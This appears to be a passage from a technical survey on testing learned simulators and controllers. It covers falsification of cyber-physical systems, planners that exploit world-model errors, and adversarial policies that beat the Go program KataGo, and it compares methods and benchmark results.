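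*ECoSim* (2026) takes the latent code of a rare manoeuvre from one recorded scene and gives it to a vehicle in a similar position elsewhere, so the manoeuvre doesn't have to be sampled from the prior. This requires at least one recorded example. A search over controls works without one, but doesn't account for which drivable paths people would take.

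## Control systems searched through their inputs and checked by replay

Engineers who test control systems can usually rerun the system on any input they like, whereas researchers who attack traffic predictors can't rerun a human driver. In a method called falsification, engineers search for an input that makes a system such as a gearbox or a pacemaker break a stated requirement. They don't have to define which states are realizable, because the search starts from a permitted initial state, chooses only among permitted input signals, and runs each candidate on the original system. Many of these searches use a learned simulator to pick the candidates. They also find realizable inputs on which the simulator is wrong, but only as a by-product.

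### Inputs instead of states

Every state that the original system enters during such a run is reachable by definition. For the pendulum, the search would choose the motor's torque at each moment. In a one-minute run, that excludes the shortened rod and the speed of 100 m/s but still includes the upright position. (Cao and colleagues' search over a car's controls works on the same principle.)

A run's robustness score is the margin by which it satisfies a requirement, and is negative if it violates the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the car's top speed in that period. If the driver starts at full throttle but eases off before 20 seconds, the car reaches 119.6 and scores about 0.4. If the driver stays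 at full throttle, the car reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2, so that input is a counterexample. The search has only ten numbers to choose, because seven throttle values and three brake values describe the whole input signal.

### A levitating magnet

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, tested a neural network that controls a magnet floating above a coil. The only input is the reference, the position where the magnet should float, which can be anywhere from 1 to 3. Whenever the magnet is off by more than about 3% of the reference, it must come back within that tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. Their search works like this:

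1. Run the system once with a random input signal and record what happens.
2. Fit a neural differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), in which a small network f gives the rate of change of the state x under the input u.
3. Turn the network into a formula. A program evolves expressions from arithmetic, sines, cosines and exponentials, and the researchers keep the one whose simulated runs best match the recorded ones.
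4. Use optimal control to choose the input at every time step so that the robustness score is as low as possible. The starting state is fixed, each step has to obey the formula, and the inputs and states have to stay within set limits.
5. Replay the input on the original system. If it breaks the requirement, stop. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, so add the run to the data, retrain from scratch and go back to step 2, up to a budget of ten runs.

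The formula's exact derivatives make step 4 faster. The researchers fixed the length of the time steps because an optimizer that could lengthen them might break the requirement through numerical error alone.

They compared their method with random search and eight tools from ARCH-COMP, a yearly falsification competition. The table gives the average number of runs of the original system per successful attempt, out of ten attempts. FReaK, the closest competitor, also uses a learned model.

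| Requirement | Kötz and colleagues | FReaK, jumps spaced apart | FReaK, three segments | Random search, three segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle within 3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 37.2 | 277.2 |
| Settle within 4% | 2.4 | 30.9 | 534.0 | 357.8 (4 of 10 succeeded) |
| Follow a set path for three seconds | 4.8 (6 of 10 succeeded) | 192.3 | 165.3 | 457.1 (8 of 10 succeeded) |

The methods searched different inputs, though. For the settling requirement, the rules in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) required the reference signal either to have jumps at least three seconds apart or to consist of exactly three constant segments. Kötz and colleagues let the reference jump at every time step, or five times a second for the settling requirements. Their counterexamples broke those requirements by changing the reference rapidly.

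The three-second gap in the rules equals the two seconds allowed for settling plus the one second the magnet must stay in place. If the reference jumps between 1 and 3 more than once a second, every one-second window includes a moment when the magnet is far from the reference, so no controller could meet the requirement. The averages fit this explanation. Loosening the tolerance from 3% to 4% made FReaK's task about 15 times as long under either rule but made no difference to Kötz and colleagues' method, so most of their advantage on the 4% requirement probably comes from the freer inputs.

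Someone must still decide which inputs the search should allow. A rapidly jumping reference signal is realizable because software could easily send it, but it reveals little about the controller, much like the unavoidable crashes that STRIVE discards.

The last requirement is a fairer test, because the reference can only move between 1.95 and 2.05. If the four failed attempts each used all ten runs, the method needed about 11 runs per counterexample, far fewer than FReaK needed, but FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts.

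### Reachable sets of a linear model

FReaK implements the method that Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*. A Koopman model replaces the state with a longer list of quantities z, chosen so that the list changes almost linearly:

z at the next step = Az + Bu,

where A and B are matrices fitted to recorded runs. For the pendulum, the list has to include sin θ, where θ is the rod's angle, because gravity's pull along the circle depends on it. But sin θ changes at the rate ω cos θ, where ω is the angular speed, so the list needs that too. The rate of change of ω cos θ contains ω² sin θ, and so on without end. Any finite list is therefore an approximation. FReaK used at most 20 quantities in the 2025 competition.

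The model's reachable set is easy to compute. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 0, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds an input between −1 and 1. It must lie between −1 and 1 after one step, between −1.9 and 1.9 after two, and between −2.71 and 2.71 after three. With more quantities, the intervals become many-sided shapes, but the calculation follows the same principle.

Bak and colleagues then use a mixed-integer program to search this set for the trajectory with the lowest robustness score. Such a program can handle yes-or-no choices, such as whether the requirement fails at a given moment, alongside ordinary numbers. They replay that trajectory's input on the original system and retrain the model if the counterexample is spurious. On 16 of 19 benchmarks, their method needed fewer simulations than every tool in the 2022 competition. It also reliably found counterexamples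 on three benchmarks where no tool had done so consistently.

The two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Kötz and colleagues use a more flexible model but a local optimizer, and most of their repeat rounds happened because the optimizer failed to finish, not because the model was wrong. A mixed-integer program can find the worst trajectory of its model, but that model is cruder, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices. Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) address this bottleneck in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*.

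The computed set is what the learned model can reach, which may differ from what the real system can reach. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) reports errors of up to a few percent in simulations and leaves bounds on the error to future work. A model that put the car's speed even 1% too low would predict a top speed of 119 at full throttle and miss the violation.

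### From testing the system to testing the model

These studies use the learned model to look for faults in the system, so a spurious counterexample is a failed attempt, though it does supply training data. When the learned simulator is itself being tested, the same counterexample is a finding, because the input is realizable, the true outcome is known and the prediction was wrong.

The learned model is not always to blame, however. Kötz and colleagues also list errors from the time steps and from smoothing as possible causes. To get usable gradients, they replaced the minimum of the scores a₁, …, a_m with

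−(1/k) ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m)),

using k = 2. This can be lower than the true minimum by as much as ln(m)/k. The settling requirement covers 181 time steps, so the possible error from this one minimum is 2.6, more than the reference's entire range. To find out whether the learned simulator is at fault, researchers can run it on the same input with accurate time steps and an exact score.

Making the simulator's errors the goal requires a different objective. With F and G now standing for whole runs of the learned simulator and the original system from a starting state x₀, the search would look for

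max ‖F(x₀, u) − G(x₀, u)‖ over all permitted input signals u.

In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) search for the same kind of mismatch between a model and its implementation, measuring differences in both value and timing. In their fuel-control example, engineers had derived the simple model from the more detailed implementation, much as a learned simulator is derived from its reference solver. Abbas and colleagues argue that checking the requirements alone is not enough, because much of a complex system's behaviour is never specified.

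This objective takes more runs because every candidate must be run on the original system, whereas Kötz and colleagues replay only the best candidate from each round. Disagreement between several learned models could narrow down the candidates, as it does in the molecular searches. The search should also continue after it finds a true violation and record the error in every replay, because a model can correctly predict that the magnet will fail to settle and still get its path badly wrong.

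Kötz and colleagues look for inputs on which the model predicts a violation, so the errors they find are mostly false alarms. Someone who approves a controller based on a simulator should worry more about the opposite error, in which the model predicts a safe run but the system fails. To find such errors, a search could maximize ρ_F(u) − ρ_G(u), the model's robustness score minus the system's.

*Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) uses part of this approach. It gives the same inputs to a physical system and its digital twin, a model updated to match the system, and chooses the next inputs partly for how much information they give about the twin. Because the reference is a physical system, measurement noise also contributes to the difference between the two.

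### The cost and accuracy of the referee

Replay requires an original system that researchers can run quickly and safely. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full drone simulation takes over 24 seconds, while a simplified model takes less than half a second. The 1,500 runs that the ARCH-COMP competition allows would take about 10 hours in the full simulation. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mention models that take hours per simulation, for which 1,500 runs would take months.

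Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, reduce computation by extending partial simulations instead of starting each one from the beginning. If runs take little enough computation, a learned model may be unnecessary. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose inputs directly, based on the signal names and the results of earlier runs. Their method needed fewer simulations on average than the competition's tools on 14 of 21 requirements.

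Safety is a harder limit on replay, because the inputs most worth replaying are those expected to cause a failure. One competition benchmark requires an F-16 not to hit the ground. Replaying a counterexample on a real aircraft could crash it, so the "original system" in the competition is itself a simulator.

That simulator also has errors. Abbas and colleagues note that a model rarely captures all of a system's physics. The car exceeded its speed limit of 120 by about 0.2, and a simulated car is unlikely to match a real one that closely.

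*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes valid inputs that the checking software rejected because the export had rounded a throttle angle up to its forbidden limit of 61.2 degrees. Some of another tool's counterexamples failed the check because the tool had ignored what happened between samples.

### Failures the model hides

Replay can expose false alarms, but not failures on inputs that are never replayed. ARIsTEO, another competition tool, uses a simple linear model in the same kind of loop. In 2026, in ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each, it never found an input that made the car break its speed limit. GLLMPro, which gets its inputs from a language model, found one on the first run in all ten attempts. ARIsTEO's model may have predicted too low a speed for such inputs, or the search on that model may have missed them, so they were never replayed.

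A statistical bound might help when a search finds no violation. The Part-X method divides the input space, fits statistical models to the robustness score in each part, and estimates the share of inputs that violate the requirement. But its results in the 2026 competition are hard to believe. One requirement is that the car must stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With inputs in the competition's fixed format, Part-X found a violation in all ten attempts, yet its 95% upper bound on the share of failing inputs was zero to the precision reported. Random search needed 74 runs on average to find a violation, which suggests the true share is over 1%.

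Replaying some inputs regardless of what the model predicts is a more direct safeguard. EXAM-Net, a tool in the 2024 competition, picked every tenth test at random. This can reveal common failures that the model doesn't predict, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Random search never found an input that made the car exceed its speed limit either.

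## Planners and Go players that reach unusual states

A planner may easily reach a failure that is too rare for random replay to find, because a plan can score well by leading to a state where the simulator predicts too good an outcome. Testers who look only at likely states leave such states unchecked.

### Picking the best plan picks out errors

A plan's predicted reward is its true reward plus the simulator's error. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each earn 10, and the simulator's errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted reward will be about 13.2, but that plan will still earn 10. The prediction is too high, even though the simulator is accurate on average, because the planner chooses the plan with the largest positive error.

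If the plans differ in true reward, some of the winner's lead is real. When true rewards and errors follow bell curves with variances s² and e², the real part of any lead is on average s²/(s² + e²). A long search tends to lower this fraction because it discards the obviously bad plans first, leaving plans that differ less in true reward but may differ just as much in error.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one example, they trained a network on records of a simulated chemical reactor run by conventional controllers. They then used gradients to plan settings for three valves to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The plan changed the valves abruptly. The reactor behaved very differently from the network's prediction, and its pressure exceeded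 the 300 kPa limit. The plan used only the valves, so none of this required an impossible state.

### Two early ways to hold a planner back

Boney and colleagues put a generative prior inside the planner, which then maximizes

G + α log p(x),

where G is the predicted reward, x is a short stretch of states and actions from the plan, p(x) is how likely that stretch is in past data, and α is a weight. The prior comes from a denoising autoencoder g, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded stretches. An ideal denoiser satisfies

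g(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p now describes the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more familiar behaviour. In practice, they subtracted the squared length of the correction from the predicted reward.

On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average score of a standard planner from 10,955 to 12,967, though scores varied by about 3,000 either way. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On Cartpole, a balancing task with few controls, the model soon became accurate and the penalty made little difference. Boney and colleagues concluded that the problem is worst when there are many controls and that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to run into it.

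They also argued that a planner would not exploit errors in the prior, because the denoiser models the slope of log p directly. The penalty they chose weakens this argument, because a planner can reduce the penalty by finding an unfamiliar stretch of trajectory that the denoiser happens to leave unchanged.

*MOPO* (2020) deals with offline reinforcement learning, in which a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of records. It replaces the reward r(s, a) for action a in state s with

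r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has 14 and 6. With λ = 1, the first wins by 9 to 8.

If u never understates the error, the resulting policy is provably almost as good as the best policy that stays where u is small. The guarantee is weak when the comparison is with a policy that has to pass through unfamiliar states, however good that policy is. The guarantee also depends on u, which methods of this kind typically estimate from disagreement among several networks, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The carbon potentials showed that networks can agree and be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the approach for real robots.

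### More planning, worse plans

The clearest recent evidence comes from Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, who tested three published world models. These models predict features that a vision network extracts from images, so a planner can score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. The planner in most of their tests was the cross-entropy method (CEM):

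1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell curve.
2. Predict where each one leads and score it.
3. Refit the bell curve to the 30 best.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds and carry out the average sequence.

Tian and colleagues also carried out the plan from every earlier round. In Wall, an agent has to get through a door into another room. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube. TwoRoom is another navigation task. "Solved, then lost" is the share of problems that the final plan failed, among those solved in at least one round.

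| Task | Success in the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Solved, then lost | Solved, then lost, with actions clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% | 1% |

On Wall, success peaked in round 11 and fell to 28% after 60 rounds. Over the 30 rounds, the predicted distance to the goal fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

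The final column shows the effect of clipping every action to the range of the training data, which helped on Wall. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before clipping, and the bad plans were unusual combinations of ordinary actions, which limits on single actions cannot exclude.

Tian and colleagues then compared the predicted and actual results of 50 candidate plans. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between plans reflected a difference in true cost in round 10, but only 44% did in round 20. If errors are independent of true costs, the ratio of the variance in true cost to the variance in error (s²/e²) fell from 5.7 to 0.8, so by round 20 errors influenced the planner's choice more than true costs did.

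Much of the error on Wall came from a fault in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The network learned both rates, and its validation error looked normal, presumably because the validation data had the same fault. The planner exploited the mismatch with actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

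A generative prior over predicted states would not have flagged these plans. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube 95% did. Distance to the training data distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. The network predicted ordinary futures that the plans would not produce, so a prior needs to cover the actions and predicted states together, as Boney and colleagues' prior does.

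Tian and colleagues' own fix, the round-trip check, does something similar. A small network estimates the total of the five actions between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions add up to something else. The check uses the total because many different sequences of five actions connect the same two states. With the check, success after 30 rounds rose to 76% on Wall and 79% on Cube. A penalty on disagreement among five networks, which is closer to MOPO, reached 61% on Wall. But the check gave no significant gain where the planner was already reliable, and on one maze task success fell from 100% to 92%.

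According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), gradient-based planners also drive world models into states that are rare or absent in the expert demonstrations these models usually learn from. This happens because the planner chooses actions only to improve its score.

### A prior in the planner and a prior in the test

Boney and colleagues' prior keeps the planner near the data. A prior used only in the adversarial search limits where developers look for failures but doesn't affect where the planner goes.

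How much this matters depends on how the planner searches. Suppose the simulator is wrongly optimistic in a region with probability ε under the prior, and the planner chooses among N independent draws from that prior. The chance that at least one draw falls in the region is

1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε.

For ε = 10⁻⁶, a single draw almost certainly avoids the faulty region, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of N = 10⁶ draws lands in it. The planner will then tend to pick that draw, because its predicted reward is too high. N also accumulates over decisions, so a controller that compares 1,000 plans per decision has considered a million after 1,000 decisions.

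To keep Nε below 1% for a million candidates, ε has to be below 10⁻⁸. Developers sampling from the prior would need about 300 million runs of the reference solver without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. An adversarial search within the prior could find the region much sooner, but finding nothing would not establish how small ε is.

The bound extends to any planner that makes no plan more than C times as likely as the prior does. Such a planner chooses the faulty region with probability at most Cε, and picking the best of N draws gives C = N. A planner that optimizes actions directly has no such limit, because it can choose a plan that the prior would almost never produce.

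CEM can quickly remove the protection. Each round keeps the best tenth of the candidates. If the new bell curve matched that tenth exactly, a region that scored well could become ten times as likely in every round. A region with a starting probability of 10⁻⁶ could then be typical after six rounds, or 1,800 candidates. Independent sampling would need about a million candidates to reach it. This assumes that scores improve on the way to the region.

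### Opponents that control only themselves

Games are a good place to test whether improbable but reachable states matter, because the rules determine what an opponent can do. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used contests between simulated humanoid robots. The attacker could change what its victim observed only by moving its own body, so every state it produced was reachable.

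In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86% after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. The adversarial blocker never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner responded badly to seeing it. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but the normal blocker's win rate rose to 78%.

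Opponents that merely behaved strangely, by moving at random or lying limp, won less than 1% of the time in this game and in a sumo game, though they won 30–50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Testing a few odd states can therefore wrongly suggest that a policy copes with odd states in general. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a density model to the activity inside the victim's network during normal play, and the activity under attack was clearly abnormal by that model. A search that used such a model as its prior would have avoided the attack.

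### A circle of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player removes an opponent's connected group of stones by filling its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). The realizable positions are those that legal moves can reach, about 10¹⁷² of them.

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, has a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. KataGo improves on the network's initial output by searching possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches per move, and recent versions are superhuman even with 64 visits.

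Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network, but in the game it could only place stones or pass. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the attacker beat it in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained again.

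The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captures it. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

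Wang and colleagues criticize a different attack on KataGo that added two badly chosen stones to a board. The resulting position is legal, but the move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Their criticism is close to the distinction between realizable and reachable states. Reachability is the stricter standard because KataGo makes half the moves, so an attacker can reach only the positions that KataGo's own play allows, which include positions with the ring.

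### Defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. Within months, a new version was winning nearly every game against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and its win rate recovered to 47%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes each area of the board mainly from its surroundings, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the attackers' win rates. The first row is from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary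 by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
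| After nine rounds, against a fresh attacker | ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a fresh attacker | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The fresh attacker was nearly useless at 4,096 visits, where the original had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. After nine rounds, the defended program beat every earlier attacker but still lost to new ones. Yet the last attacker used 26% as much computing power as the program it beat, and the fresh one used less than 5%. The new rings look much like the old ones to a person.

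*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a better result for a network that mixes the two designs. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat a convolutional network in 70% of 720 games and the mixed network in 24%. But the mixed network faced only that fixed attacker, and KataGo's history suggests that it would do worse against an attacker trained against it.

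More recently, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" because rings come in too many variations to cover with examples. KataGo has also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. Those improvements are in ordinary games, however, and Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that a transformer alone removes the weakness.

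### Why ordinary games gave so little warning

KataGo learns from games against itself, which rarely contain rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, its developer explains that these games cover ordinary fights between groups decently, but what the network learns from those fights doesn't transfer well to rings. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion, suggests that the network may have learned a simple way of counting liberties that works in more than 99.9% of cases. On a ring, a count that passes from stone to stone could go around and include the same liberties again.

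The "gift" attack has a similar history. It depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position, which almost never changes which move is best. The shape is fairly common in real games and nearly always harmless there, so even a prior that recognized it would not mark it as dangerous.

A prior fitted to ordinary games would also assign the attackers' play a negligible probability because a game's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If 20 of the attacker's moves were each ten times less likely than typical ones under this prior, the whole game would be 10²⁰ times less likely than a typical game. Yet a captured ring is the usual outcome against this attacker. People had used KataGo as an opponent and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

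### Where Go differs from a physical simulator

KataGo plays out continuations with the exact rules of Go, so its network can misjudge who is winning, but the positions it searches are always correct. A planner with a learned simulator can also get the next state wrong. This probably explains why more visits made KataGo harder to beat, while more rounds of CEM made plans on Wall worse. Searching far enough ahead in Go eventually reveals the capture, but every round of CEM used the same faulty model. Results from Go may therefore understate how much harm a planner can do with a learned simulator.

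In another respect, planners are in less danger than the Go attacks suggest. An attacker tries to make KataGo lose and will use any mistake that helps. A planner working alone seeks reward, so it goes to states where the simulator overestimates reward and avoids those where it underestimates it, which leaves many errors untouched. The attacks on KataGo also took a lot of computing, over 2,200 GPU-days for the first ring attacker.

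Legal moves are also much easier to define than physically possible actions. The rules of Go fit on a page, whereas a robot's reachable states depend on friction, wear and how hard its motors can push. (Models that generate sequences of moves are an intermediate case, because they have to infer the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks such models, and finds that training them to predict a probability distribution over moves makes weaker attacks take up to nearly three times as long.)

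### Testing where the planner goes

Go has 10¹⁷² positions and a physical system has infinitely many states, so testers cannot check every reachable state and have to concentrate on some of them. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect play is unattainable, and they measure how much computing it takes to find one. A prior fitted to data is a natural guide to which states to test, but testers can also use the states that the planner chooses, since those are the ones its users will rely on.

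Tian and colleagues' test runs the planner on about 50 problems, carries out the plan from each round on the true system, and counts the problems that the planner solves in one round but fails in a later one. With 30 rounds per problem, the test needs about 1,500 runs on the true system, which is easy in a simulation but slow or dangerous on a real robot.

The result holds only for the planner and the amount of search tested. On Wall, the standard procedure stops after ten rounds, just before plans start to get worse, and lets the agent plan again if it misses the goal. This procedure succeeded 88% of the time, so a developer who tested nothing else would have little reason to suspect that 30 rounds could make plans so much worse. Testers should therefore search for longer than the planner will in use, and repeat the test after any upgrade to the optimizer or computer.

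Developers can also widen the tested region in stages. Boney and colleagues' program plans with its penalty, acts, adds the results to its data, retrains the model and plans again. The penalty keeps each plan at most moderately unfamiliar, so the planner moves outwards gradually, as the molecular search did on the double well, and can end up far from the original data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* also adds the planner's own trajectories to the training data.

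A program that chooses its own test states can miss failures that arise only when others act in ways it would not. KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself, but they did not expose its weakness with ring-shaped groups. Both sides used the same network, which evaluated the capture as impossible, so neither side tried it. A driving planner could have the same problem if its developers tested it only in traffic that behaves as its own predictor predicts.

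A separate attacker can search where the planner would not, but a single attacker tends to find one weakness and keep exploiting it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to collect good examples of many kinds instead of a single best one. MADRID needs no training, which could matter because in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. These researchers also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it.

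Xiao and colleagues' image classifiers were robust to one kind of search but still vulnerable to another, so developers should run the final test with an attacker that was not used in training.
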